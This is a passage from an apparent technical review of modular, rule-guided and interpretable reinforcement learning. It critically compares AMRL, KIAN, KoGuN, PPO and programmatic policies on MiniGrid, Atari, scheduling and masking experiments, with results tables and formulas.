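| KIAN | 0.93 (0.005) | 0.11 (0.29) | 0.87 (0.02) | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.92 (0.007) |
| KoGuN | 0.32 (0.36) | 0.03 (0.04) | 0.90 (0.01) | 0.52 (0.44) | 0.93 (0.009) |
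| PPO | 0.13 (0.20) | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.62 (0.36) | 0.07 (0.16) | 0.93 (0.01) |

AMRL's clearest win is on the 8×8 DoorKey grid. Its tiny standard deviation there means it learned the task in all ten runs. KIAN averaged 0.11, which is what one successful run and nine failures would produce. Wolf and Musolesi plotted KIAN's weights and found that it relied too much on the database of empty-room walks and too little on the Unlock skill. On the 6×6 grid, KIAN did as well as AMRL.

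LavaCrossing comes closest to testing the rules alone, because Wolf and Musolesi judged only the rules informative there. On the easier map, every agent with modules beat PPO by at least 0.24. AMRL also had the smallest share of unsafe actions during training, such as touching lava or walking into a wall, with KIAN close behind. On the harder map, KIAN's lead over AMRL is only about half the standard error of the difference, so ten runs are too few to rank them. KoGuN roughly matched AMRL on both maps, so feeding the knowledge into a network seems to have worked as well here as weighing it with a selector.

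In the Empty room, all five agents finished with nearly the same score but learned at different speeds. In another experiment, which stopped after 150,000 frames, AMRL averaged 0.92, compared with 0.60 for hard selection, 0.50 for KoGuN and 0.41 for KIAN.

Wolf and Musolesi say that the advantage over PPO shrinks as fewer modules are informative, but the final scores don't follow that pattern. The modules raised the final score in LavaCrossing, where only one was informative, and made no difference to it in Empty, where two were. PPO's score without modules predicts the benefit better. PPO finds the goal in the Empty room without help, so modules can only speed up its learning there.

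### What the informativeness test varied

Wolf and Musolesi also trained the agents with modules of low, medium and high informativeness. Training lasted 300,000 frames on the DoorKey grid and 200,000 in the Empty room.

| Task and level | Skill and database from | Rules | AMRL | AMRL, hard | KIAN | KoGuN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8, low | Empty 5×5 | None | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
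| DoorKey 8×8, medium | DoorKey 5×5 | All six | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| DoorKey 8×8, high | DoorKey 6×6 | All six | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Empty 16×16, low | Empty 5×5 | None | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Empty 16×16, medium | Empty 8×8 | All six | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Empty 16×16, high | Empty 16×16 | All six | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

On the DoorKey grid, the low and medium levels differ in both the rules and the source of the other two modules, so the test can't show which change mattered. The increase for AMRL is also small, and its spread suggests it came from a single successful run.

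AMRL's score rises from 0.12 at medium to 0.93 at high, while the rules stay the same. The largest gain in the experiment therefore came from a better database, a better skill (a neural network, and the least readable of the three modules), or both.

The main experiment used the same six rules with the Unlock skill and the empty-room database, and AMRL scored 0.94. If the training lengths were similar, a skill trained on half of the task helped more than one trained on the whole task in a 5×5 grid, possibly because the grid has so little floor space that an agent trained there never learns to search. A designer who judged how informative the skills were by the names of their source tasks would probably have ranked them in the opposite order.

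A more informative skill made little difference in the Empty room, even when it came from the same 16×16 room. An agent that follows a well-trained skill from that room should solve the task from the first episode. But AMRL averaged only 0.88 after 200,000 frames, so it apparently spent much of that time learning which module to follow.

The test never varied actionability or interpretability. To measure the effect of interpretability, researchers would have to give an agent the same advice in a readable and an unreadable form. AMRL's selector learns only from the probabilities that a module returns, so a neural network that exactly copied the rule module's outputs would produce the same learning curve. Readability can help AMRL only indirectly, by making the rules easier for people to write and correct.

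Syed varied informativeness more cleanly on the 5×5 DoorKey grid by changing how many of three essential facts a knowledge graph contained. One fact was that a key opens a door. When the graph supplied extra reward for progress, the average area under the learning curve was 0.36 with none of the facts, 0.53 with one, 0.52 with two and 0.66 with all three.

In a larger test with thirty runs per condition, the complete graph raised this score from 0.39 to 0.65 when used as extra reward and to 0.69 when used to mask actions. Shuffling the graph's connections brought the scores back down to 0.45 and 0.34. The shuffled triples were as easy to read as the original ones, so the gain must have come from the content of the original triples. Most of the gain was in speed. By the end of training, 21 of the 30 agents without a graph had solved the task, compared with 29 with the extra reward and 26 with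 the mask.

### Weak baselines and uncounted training

The KoGuN in Wolf and Musolesi's comparison just adds the modules' advice to the network's inputs. It is much simpler than Zhang and colleagues' original agent, which learned faster than PPO in their own tests. It leaves out the original's adjustable fuzzy rules, its hypernetwork and the schedule that gives the rules a large share of the decision early in training.

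According to the paper's main text, this input contains each module's preferences separately, but according to the appendix, it contains their average. The number of parameters fits the appendix. This KoGuN has 448 more parameters than PPO, exactly enough to connect seven numbers to a layer of 64 units, while three separate sets of seven would need 1,344. A network that receives only the average can't learn to follow the Unlock skill and ignore the database, which the 8×8 DoorKey task seems to require.

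The baselines' scores also change from one experiment to another. The last column in this table gives scores from a test of robustness to useless modules, measured before Wolf and Musolesi added any. All the scores are for the 8×8 DoorKey grid.

| Agent | Main experiment | Informativeness test, high level | Robustness test, no useless modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRL | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| KIAN | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
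| KoGuN | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The middle column uses different modules, but Wolf and Musolesi don't explain the gap between the other two columns. On the 6×6 grid, KoGuN's score varies even more, from 0.32 in the main experiment to 0.93 in the robustness test. AMRL comes first or ties for first in each of these comparisons, so its rank is more reliable than the size of its lead.

A more serious problem is that the comparison doesn't count the experience that went into the modules. Someone had to train the Unlock skill and the agent that produced the database. Wolf and Musolesi don't say how many frames either of them took. The full cost of learning a task is

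$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{task}} + N_{\text{skill}} + N_{\text{database}}$$

and the learning curves show only $N_{\text{task}}$. The missing terms could be large. The high-level skill for DoorKey came from the 6×6 grid, where plain PPO averaged only 0.13 in the main experiment. If PPO trained that skill, it must have needed a longer run than that. The high-level skill for the Empty room came from the room itself, so somebody had already solved the task that the agent was supposed to learn.

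Reuse can justify this expense. If plain PPO needs $N_{\text{plain}}$ frames per task, the modules pay for themselves after $n$ tasks, where

$$n\,(N_{\text{plain}} - N_{\text{task}}) > N_{\text{skill}} + N_{\text{database}}$$

For example, modules that take 600,000 frames to train and save 250,000 per task give a net saving from the third task onwards. Written rules need no training frames, which is an advantage over skills. But none of the experiments trained AMRL with rules as its only supplied module, so they don't show how much rules alone would have helped.

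The modules add little to model size or running time. AMRL is almost the same size as PPO, and even KIAN has only about 5 per cent more trainable parameters. AMRL chooses actions more slowly, but this adds only about 35 seconds over 300,000 frames. The delay would matter more for an agent with a much larger database.

### Policies that are readable throughout

AMRL's dynamic module is a complete neural policy, so the readable modules can't limit the final score as long as the selector learns to switch to the dynamic module. An agent without such a network is a stricter test of whether readability lowers performance.

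Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, replaced the network that predicts Q-values with lists of weighted rules, one list for each action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_{a,i}\,\phi_{a,i}(s)$$

Here $\phi_{a,i}(s)$ is 1 if all the conditions of rule $i$ hold and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_{a,i}$ is the rule's weight. In Blackjack, for instance, one rule adds 0.349 to the value of standing when the player's cards total at least 20. To update a list, the algorithm drops the rule with the smallest weight, adds the one that best reduces the remaining error and recalculates all the weights. The agent also stores past steps and learns from random samples of them, as neural Q-learning agents usually do.

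Yang and colleagues allowed ten rules per action and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared the rules with a Q-table, which stores a separate value for each action in each state, and with three neural methods: the deep Q-network (DQN), A2C and PPO. In Postman, the agent collects and delivers items on a grid.

| Task | Q-table | DQN | A2C | PPO | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −149.0 | −147.5 | −157.2 | −150.4 | −147.7 |
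| Cliff Walking | −13.0 | −13.0 | −14.6 | −101.3 | −13.0 |
| Taxi | 10.6 | 3.3 | – | −64.1 | −21.5 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.464 |
| Postman 4×4 | 34.8 | 23.0 | −90.3 | 24.5 | 34.3 |
| Postman 5×5 | 35.8 | 33.8 | 15.8 | −58.1 | 32.5 |
| Postman 7×7 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 2.9 | −91.6 | 28.6 |

The rules matched or nearly matched the best method in every task except Taxi, where the agent has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Yang and colleagues think ten rules per action are too few for such a complex task. But more rules aren't always better. They tried 5, 10, 20 and 50 rules per action in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to reach a flag at the top of a hill. The agent earned the most reward with ten rules per action but reached the flag most often with fifty.

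Some of the neural scores are too low to represent what a network can do. Cliff Walking is a small grid with a short safe route, and PPO's average of −101 means it usually failed to find that route. The Q-table did at least as well as the rules in five of the seven tasks, so these tasks are small enough to solve without generalizing between states. A short rule list would be more impressive in a game with too many states for a table.

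*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) trains a network that can be converted into logical rules. The first layer learns combinations of conditions that must hold together, and the second learns which of these combinations favour each action. After training, the method removes unnecessary connections and rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. Each unit then works as a logical "and" or "or", and the network becomes a program. If the best policy is random, the method rounds only the first layer, and the program keeps probabilities for the actions.

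In Blackjack, this can separate the performance lost to the design from the performance lost to the conversion. All three policies in this table pick each action at random according to its probability.

| Policy | Average return | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | −0.057 | 42.8% |
| Logical network before conversion | −0.068 | 42.2% |
| Extracted rules | −0.099 | 40.8% |

Most of the loss comes from the conversion, because rounding discards the difference between strong and weak evidence. In one failed case, a unit had learned to let a heavily weighted input override a lightly weighted one. Rounding made the two weights equal and reversed the unit's output, so the program recommended two actions at once.

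Baugh and colleagues could not find settings that let PPO train their network in Taxi, so they trained an ordinary network and then trained their own to copy it. After conversion, the policy failed to finish within the step limit from an average of 3.3 out of 300 starting positions when it took its most likely action at each step. PPO can solve Taxi with an ordinary network, but training depends heavily on the settings, so PPO's score of −64 in Yang and colleagues' comparison probably reflects poor settings.

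In a corridor with three closed doors, 26 of 32 training runs produced an agent that could finish, and Baugh and colleagues extracted a working program from 25 of them. All 25 took the minimum number of steps. The team then created two versions with a different ending, in which the agent had to use the "toggle" action either in front of the goal or while standing on it. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed both versions without retraining. The program solved both after Baugh and colleagues edited a few rules by hand.

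### A readable scheduler that beat PPO

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies the third design, ProRL, to job shop scheduling, in which each job consists of operations that need particular machines in a fixed order. The aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules, such as "do the shortest operation first". ProRL learns a short if-else program that chooses among five such rules at each step, and it competes with a neural policy that makes the same kind of choice.

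Each condition in the program is a weighted sum of five measurements, such as the share of machines that are free. One published program has two conditions and uses three of the five dispatching rules. To find a program, ProRL randomly changes the structure of the current one. For each new structure, it tries different weights, using a statistical model of earlier results to decide which to try next. It then keeps the best program and repeats. Conditions can be nested at most four deep, because large programs are hard to read.

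Hu and colleagues also trained PPO to choose among the same dispatching rules, using 10,000 practice schedules, or episodes, per problem. The table shows the percentage by which schedules took longer than the best known ones, for some of the 16 problem sets in the main comparison. DMU and TA are two standard collections of problems.

| Problems (jobs × machines) | Best single dispatching rule | PPO | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | Best other neural scheduler |
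|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMU, 20 × 15 | 22.8 | 23.3 | 18.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| DMU, 40 × 20 | 27.9 | 25.3 | 20.7 | 15.2 | 14.8 |
| TA, 15 × 15 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| TA, 50 × 20 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| TA, 100 × 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

With only 100 episodes, ProRL beat PPO on all 16 sets. With 10,000 episodes each, ProRL trained in about 22 minutes per problem and PPO in more than an hour. This is the strongest result for readable policies among the three designs, because PPO chose from the same dispatching rules.

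However, ProRL and PPO differ in how they learn as well as in what they produce. PPO has to use a single reward at the end to work out which of many choices made a schedule late. ProRL only compares the final results of whole programs, and Hu and colleagues credit much of its success to this. The same kind of search might also find good weights for a very small neural network, but it would be much harder with thousands of weights. ProRL may therefore benefit from its programs being small rather than readable.

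The last column shows the best of several neural schedulers that pick operations directly, or generate and improve complete schedules, instead of choosing among dispatching rules. They often use much more computation for each new problem. On 13 of the 16 sets, at least one of them beat ProRL. Limiting the agent to five familiar dispatching rules makes its decisions easier to follow, but probably also excludes some of the best schedules.

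### Copies of neural policies, and unequal information

Designers can also train a neural policy first and then fit a readable one to its decisions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports that decision trees made this way sometimes slightly beat the original networks in two Atari games, while linear models usually did worse. Fidelity, which measures a model's agreement with the original policy, doesn't reliably indicate how well the model plays. In Ms. Pac-Man, one simple model had 83 per cent fidelity and still played badly. In Road Runner, a tree with only 55 per cent fidelity outscored its original. This approach can't reduce the experience needed, because the network has to learn the game first.

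In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues also copied expert networks into small programs, and found that no single type of policy gave the best trade-off between interpretability and performance across tasks.

Readable policies may also look better than they are because they receive more convenient information. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examined earlier claims that programs cope better than networks with unfamiliar situations. One set of tasks used Karel, a grid world where a robot moves and handles markers. The programs could test only a few facts, such as whether the way ahead was clear, but the networks in the original comparison received the whole grid or had a more complicated design.

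The researchers gave a simple network the same sparse information as the programs, along with its own last action. They trained it on small grids and tested it on 100×100 grids:

| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network, sparse information | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

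In a car-racing simulator, the original networks crashed on every unfamiliar track while the programs finished. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They changed the reward to make the networks more cautious, and between 69 and 100 per cent of the networks that had learned their training track could then finish an unfamiliar one. But only 13 of 30 networks learned the first training track, and only 4 of 15 learned the second.

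### A fairer test

Researchers could find out what each module in AMRL contributes by training it with the rules alone, the skill alone, the database alone, and all three together. They could also adapt Syed's shuffling test by swapping the recommended actions between rules, which would make the advice wrong while keeping the number and form of the rules the same.

The effect of readability is harder to isolate, because replacing AMRL's rules with an exact neural copy would make no difference. A more useful test would compare equally informative modules. For example, researchers could train a neural module until it scores as well on its own as the rule module does, then give each module to an otherwise identical agent. If both agents learn equally fast, the rules' advantage is that they avoid the experience needed to train the neural module. The closest existing comparison is in NEXUS, where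 Emunds and colleagues used the same kinds of skills with either a neural or a rule-based meta-policy and got similar scores in the normal version of Seaquest.

The comparison with PPO should also be fairer. One version of PPO should receive as many extra frames as it took to produce the skill and the database. Another should start from the skill's parameters and continue training on the new task, which would show whether a modular agent uses old experience better than ordinary fine-tuning does.

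Counting only training frames leaves out the time people spend on the rules. Someone had to choose the six MiniGrid rules and write the code that applies them. In a simulated grid world, where 300,000 frames take very little compute, that effort could easily outweigh the training it saves. The same rules could be well worth writing for a real robot, where every trial takes time and can cause damage.

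## What happens when modules are wrong, irrelevant or in conflict?

A written rule spares a robot trial and error only if the rule is right. An agent with a selector can learn to give bad modules less weight, which partly protects it from them. So far, researchers have mostly tested this protection with useless modules, which do less harm than wrong ones.

### Modules that advise at random

Wolf and Musolesi added one, three or five modules to agents that already had the rules, a skill, a database and a part that learns from scratch. Each added module gave all seven actions the same probability in every state. The table shows the average final reward over ten training runs.

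| Task | Agent | No random modules | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing S9N1 | AMRL, soft selection | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | AMRL, hard selection | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| | KIAN | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| | KoGuN | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | AMRL, soft selection | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| | AMRL, hard selection | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
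| | KIAN | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| | KoGuN | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Empty 16×16 | AMRL, soft selection | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| | AMRL, hard selection | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| | KIAN | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | KoGuN | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

On the 6×6 DoorKey grid, hard selection fell from 0.94 to 0.02 with five random modules, while the other agents never dropped below 0.92.

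Wolf and Musolesi conclude that AMRL with soft selection reaches near-optimal reward regardless of how many random modules it has. The lava results support this, but the results on the larger DoorKey grid don't. Successful runs there score about 0.95, so about four of the ten runs probably failed where the average was 0.57, and two or three where it was 0.70. The difference between the results with three and five random modules could easily be due to chance. But having several random modules probably does reduce reward, because all twenty runs with one or none succeeded. Training stopped after 300,000 frames, so the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

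A rough calculation shows why long tasks suffer most. Suppose the selector starts with equal weights, the Unlock skill gives the correct action a probability of 1, and every other module spreads its probability evenly over the seven actions. With four modules, the agent takes the correct action with probability $1/4 + (3/4)(1/7)$, or 0.36. With nine, this falls to 0.24. Trained agents on this grid take about eleven actions to unlock the door, and eleven correct actions in a row are 86 times less likely with nine modules than with four. The real difference is smaller because an agent can recover from a wrong turn, but the first reward still comes much later.

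Hard selection starts with the same action probabilities, so its collapse must come from its noisier learning signal. KIAN's weakness is that it limits how unequal its weights can be. With five random modules and four others, the random modules' combined weight is always at least 14 per cent. An agent facing lava would step into it at least 2 per cent of the time, however long it trained. This may be why KIAN's lava score falls steadily as the number of random modules grows.

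If the network in this version of KoGuN receives only the average of the modules' preferences, the test is easier for it. Adding five uniform modules to three informative ones shrinks the differences between actions in that average to three-eighths of their size in every state, so the network can undo the shrinkage by scaling up its input.

### Irrelevant policies

Chiu and colleagues ran a similar test on KIAN with the MiniGrid task Unlock. They started with two relevant policies, then added two irrelevant ones, then two more. Performance declined only marginally, and the agents consistently earned high rewards. But they warn that with a very large set of policies, neither KIAN nor the similar methods they tested are guaranteed to learn faster than an agent given no policies. Unlock ends when the door opens, so it is shorter than DoorKey, where KIAN did much worse with random modules.

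The harm an irrelevant rule does also depends on how the designer groups the rules. AMRL's rule about balls has no effect in a room without balls, because the rule module averages only the rules that apply. KIAN treats each rule as a separate module, which must return some probabilities and receive some weight in every state. This lets the selector weight each rule separately, but an irrelevant rule can then dilute the others.

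### Wrong advice

A module that favours no action is the least harmful kind of bad module, because it never rules out the correct action and mainly makes the agent explore more. Wolf and Musolesi did not test modules that consistently recommend the wrong action.

Adding a fifth module to the four in the calculation above, again with equal weights, shows the difference. If the fifth module gives every action the same probability, the correct action has a combined probability of 0.31 and every other action 0.11. If it always recommends the same wrong action, that action and the correct one each have a probability of 0.29.

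Consistently wrong advice is also easier to detect than uniform advice. When an action turns out badly, the selector lowers a module's score in proportion to the module's share of that action's probability minus its weight. For the wrong action in this example, the wrong module has a share of 0.7 and a weight of 0.2, a difference of 0.5. A uniform module in its place would have a difference of only 0.05. But the selector can learn from this only once the agent has begun to earn reward. In DoorKey, every failure scores zero, so a wrong module could prevent the first success without being identifiable from the data as the cause.

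Advice that is right in most states but wrong in a few may be even harder to handle. The selector learns to give the module a high weight where its advice is useful. Because the selector is a neural network that treats similar states similarly, it may also give the module a high weight in a state where the advice is dangerous.

Researchers could measure how much wrong knowledge a selector can tolerate by building modules from a trained expert policy. Each module would recommend the expert's least likely action in a chosen fraction $q$ of states and copy the expert in the rest. The break-even point for each selector would be the value of $q$ above which the agent learns more slowly than plain PPO. One version of the experiment should scatter the errors over all states, and another should concentrate them, for example in front of doors. A third should include several copies of the same faulty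 module, since modules from one source may share its mistakes. Researchers should report how many runs succeed and continue each experiment long enough to distinguish slow learning from failure.

It would also be useful to test the agent with a module that breaks after training. AMRL's selector doesn't receive the modules' proposals, so its weights would not change at first if one module's proposals became bad. Occasionally replacing modules with faulty ones during training might prepare the agent for this, just as the Go agent learned to cope with poor neighbours by training with some.

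### Correct rules with faulty information

A correct rule can also lead to a bad decision if the agent misperceives the situation. Emunds and colleagues tested this with NEXUS, whose rules choose skills based on the positions of objects. They made the object detector miss an object 10 per cent of the time, and the agent then used the object's last known position. They also added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to each object's measurements.

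When this noise appeared only after training, every method performed much worse in Seaquest, though the two NEXUS versions with rules still rescued a relatively high number of divers. When the noise was also present during training, all the NEXUS versions performed only slightly worse. In Kangaroo, all the agents improved when the noise appeared only after training. When it was also present during training, their performance rose or fell only slightly.

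The rules may tolerate this noise better than the skills. In Seaquest, the rule for fighting applies when an enemy is less than 40 pixels away. If the submarine and a shark are 44 pixels apart horizontally and both positions have a 3-pixel error, the distance appears to be below 40 about one time in six. At 50 pixels, this happens less than one time in a hundred. Such a mistake may waste only a step or so, because NEXUS chooses a skill again at every step. A few pixels can matter for the skills because they have to aim and dodge.

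Emunds and colleagues suggest that noise during training made the agents in Kangaroo explore more and rely less on accidental patterns. Training noise can't explain why agents trained without it also improved. Perhaps small errors in position sometimes freed an agent that was stuck.

### Unsafe actions during training

Even a small weight on a bad module can matter when one mistake ends the episode. AMRL had the fewest unsafe actions during training in Wolf and Musolesi's experiments, but their count doesn't separate fatal mistakes from minor ones. It treats touching lava, which kills the agent, the same as walking into a wall, which the agent survives.

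Reward on the lava maps is only a loose measure of safety, because an agent that safely turns on the spot until time runs out earns the same zero as one that walks into lava. Wolf and Musolesi therefore overstate the link when they argue that the higher rewards of agents with modules correspond directly to fewer unsafe actions.

Soft selection alone can't reduce AMRL's risk to zero, because the dynamic module always has some weight and gives every action some probability. Suppose the rule module has 99 per cent of the weight and the remaining modules together give the step into lava a probability of 0.2. The risk is then 0.002 per step, or 18 per cent over a hundred steps in front of lava.

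### Masking forbidden actions

Wolf and Musolesi's remedy is module prioritization, in which trusted rules limit what the other modules can make the agent do. The rules supply a mask $\Lambda_a$, which is 0 for a forbidden action and 1 for any other. The agent multiplies its mixed policy by the mask and rescales the result:

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\Lambda_a\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b \Lambda_b\, \pi(b \mid s)}$$

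In the earlier lava example, the mixture gave left, right and forward probabilities of (0.285, 0.285, 0.43). Multiplying these by the lava rule's mask, (1, 1, 0), leaves (0.285, 0.285, 0), and dividing by the remaining total of 0.57 gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). A zero in the mask always rules out an action, whereas in an average, an action that one module gives zero can still get a positive probability from the others.

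Wolf and Musolesi's formula is the product without the division. But an agent that sampled from (0.285, 0.285, 0) would have no action to take 43 per cent of the time. PPO would also use the wrong probability, 0.285, for a turn that the agent makes half the time. In Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, the softmax does the rescaling. The program first sets the network's score for each forbidden action to minus infinity, so the softmax divides by the total for the remaining actions.

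The mask also changes what the selector learns. In the lava example, all three modules divide their remaining probability equally between left and right, so the selector can't learn from either turn which module to trust. The agent also never steps forward, so it never learns that the goal rule is dangerous here. If someone removed the mask after training, the agent might be as likely to step into the lava as before. A mask used in training should therefore normally stay on when people use the agent.

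A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks a rule. *VAM* (2026), a study of masking in chess, shows that a finite penalty only discourages an action, while an infinite one has the same effect on the best policy as a mask. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues that penalties make a definite fact, that an action is not allowed, harder to learn by mixing it with a noisy reward signal. The agent also has to break the rule during training to find out about the penalty.

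### When rules conflict

The mask must come from the individual rules, before the rule module averages them. In the lava example, the average is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which has no zeros and so forbids nothing. But not every zero in a rule's output should count as a prohibition. The goal rule returns (0, 0, 1) because it recommends going forward. If those zeros were also treated as prohibitions, the goal rule would forbid both turns, the lava rule would forbid going forward, and the agent would have no action left.

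Stappert and colleagues describe two ways to combine masks. A conjunction allows an action only if both masks allow it. A priority order applies only the more important mask whenever it forbids anything, and otherwise applies the other one. If the lava rule has priority over the goal rule, the agent can turn left or right. However, a priority order can ignore the less important mask even when the two are compatible, so a conjunction is better for two safety rules. In a paint-shop scheduling problem, Stappert and colleagues use a conjunction to exclude impossible actions and a priority order to rank their rules of thumb.

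Masking can also make the agent go back and forth. If the lava rule makes it turn left, the goal is now on its right, so the goal rule recommends turning back towards the lava. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar behaviour found in earlier work on safety filters, which override unsafe actions. In AMRL, the dynamic module would have to learn the way around the lava.

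### What "zero unsafe actions" requires

Wolf and Musolesi say that prioritization reduces unsafe actions to zero if the rules are accurate and cover all cases. They present this as a consequence of the design, not a measured result. In LavaCrossing, the condition is easy to meet because lava doesn't move and the agent can always turn away. But if the agent relied on a camera that missed lava one time in ten, a correct rule would fail to apply in those cases.

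In other settings, a rule that checks only the next step intervenes too late. A car that needs 30 metres to stop can't avoid a wall 10 metres ahead, so a rule against driving into walls would have to apply much earlier. Oh and colleagues therefore define a safe action as one that keeps the agent within the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. Their perfect safety filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

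An agent that learns the best policy with a safety filter in place, and keeps the filter afterwards, provably gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and that the environment's rules do not change. It does not cover how quickly the agent learns. In tests on Safety Gymnasium tasks, agents with a filter never broke a safety constraint during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of agents without one.

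### The cost of a mask that is too strict

The proof doesn't cover a filter that forbids safe actions. Suppose a cautious designer forbids the agent in LavaCrossing from entering any tile next to lava. The only gap in each stream has lava beside it, so an agent that followed this rule could never reach the goal. With soft selection, the agent could learn to give the rule little weight, but training wouldn't help if the rule were a mask, because the dynamic module couldn't make up for it.

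Stappert and colleagues describe a milder case, an inventory problem. An agent decides how much stock to order, paying 1 for each unit it holds and either 1 or 4 for each sale it misses. A standard rule of thumb recommends ordering enough to bring stock plus incoming orders up to a fixed level. One mask allowed only orders close to the recommended amount, and another allowed only orders at least that large. The table gives the average cost, so lower is better.

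| Cost of a missed sale | Delivery time | No mask | Close to the rule | At least the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The rule of thumb gets closer to the best policy as missed sales become more expensive. The masks raised costs by up to 16 per cent when missed sales were cheap and lowered costs by up to 5 per cent when they were expensive. Stappert and colleagues trained one policy for each setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the pattern shows how a change in prices can make a helpful mask harmful even if the rule stays the same.

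Strict masks worked well in their other two problems. In the paint shop, an agent had to reorder cars to avoid changing colours. With the largest storage area, using all the masks roughly halved the number of colour changes, although one mask enforced a rule the researchers could not prove optimal. In the third problem, an agent could switch off a building's air conditioning for only three of the day's 96 quarter-hours, and had to keep electricity use below 1.24 units all day. Without a mask, it never learned to do this. An untrained agent that switches the air conditioning off at random half the time uses up its three chances in about six steps, long before the peak.

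Here the mask allowed switching off only when the forecast was above a threshold. With moderately noisy forecasts, the agent succeeded on 23 per cent of days with a threshold of 0.80, 31 per cent with 1.00 and 61 per cent with 1.20. The strictest mask worked best because it reserved the three chances for the likely peaks, but it also came close to giving the agent the solution.

Designers can have the agent learn safety limits instead of writing them by hand. *FAITH* (2026) trains a safety filter separately from the policy that performs the task, so the task reward needs no safety penalty. The filter could be less restrictive than a cautious handwritten rule. But it learns partly from stored examples of unsafe behaviour, so the agent has to make some mistakes first. It is also harder to check what a learned filter forbids than what a written rule forbids.

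Researchers could test either kind of limit in a simulator by recording every action the limit blocks, then replaying the same situation with the action allowed. If the agent could still have avoided harm, the block was needless. They could measure the opposite error rate by counting the harmful actions that the limit let through. A designer could then see whether relaxing a rule would reduce needless blocks without allowing more accidents.

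## Can people understand an agent built this way?

Before relaxing a rule, a designer needs to know how the agent uses it and what the agent would do without it. Wolf and Musolesi argue that modularity makes an agent easier to understand because a person has only a few modules to read, however many situations the agent meets, and the selector's weights show which modules the agent relied on at each step. They also expect an agent to have fewer modules than actions. For example, their MiniGrid agent has four modules and seven actions.

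### What the selector's weights show

Wolf and Musolesi's main evidence is a plot of AMRL's weights on the 8×8 DoorKey grid. They ran ten trained agents through the same episode and averaged the weights at each step. On average, the agents picked up the key with their sixth action and unlocked the door with their eleventh. Weight then moved from the Unlock skill to the dynamic module. A person would expect this shift, because the agent still had to reach the goal.

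The plot shows when the agents changed modules, but not why. The selector might respond to the open door or to the goal coming into view, which often happen at about the same time. To find out which, someone would have to test the agent with the door open and the goal out of sight. Wolf and Musolesi also warn that weights are not comparable across start positions or layouts, so readers can't safely use this plot to predict the weights in the next episode.

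According to Wolf and Musolesi, a person can gain insight into the agent's actions from the selector's outputs alone if the modules are interpretable. But two of the four modules are neural networks, and the name of one of them, the dynamic module, doesn't describe its purpose. When the selector gives that module most of the weight, the weights correctly show that the agent is relying on its least readable part.

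A large weight also doesn't mean that a module made a difference, because several modules may recommend the same action. One way to check is to remove module $M$ and rescale the other weights so that they add up to 1. The probability of action $a$ becomes

$$\pi_{-M}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s) - w_M(s)\,\pi_M(a \mid s)}{1 - w_M(s)}$$

The following invented example leaves out the memory module and uses the same weights in two states. In the first state, the agent faces the key. In the second, the key is out of view and no rule applies, so the rule module gives all seven actions the same probability.

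| | Weight | Facing the key: "pick up" | Key out of view: "turn left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule module | 0.2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Skill module | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Dynamic module | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Agent's policy | | 0.89 | 0.62 |
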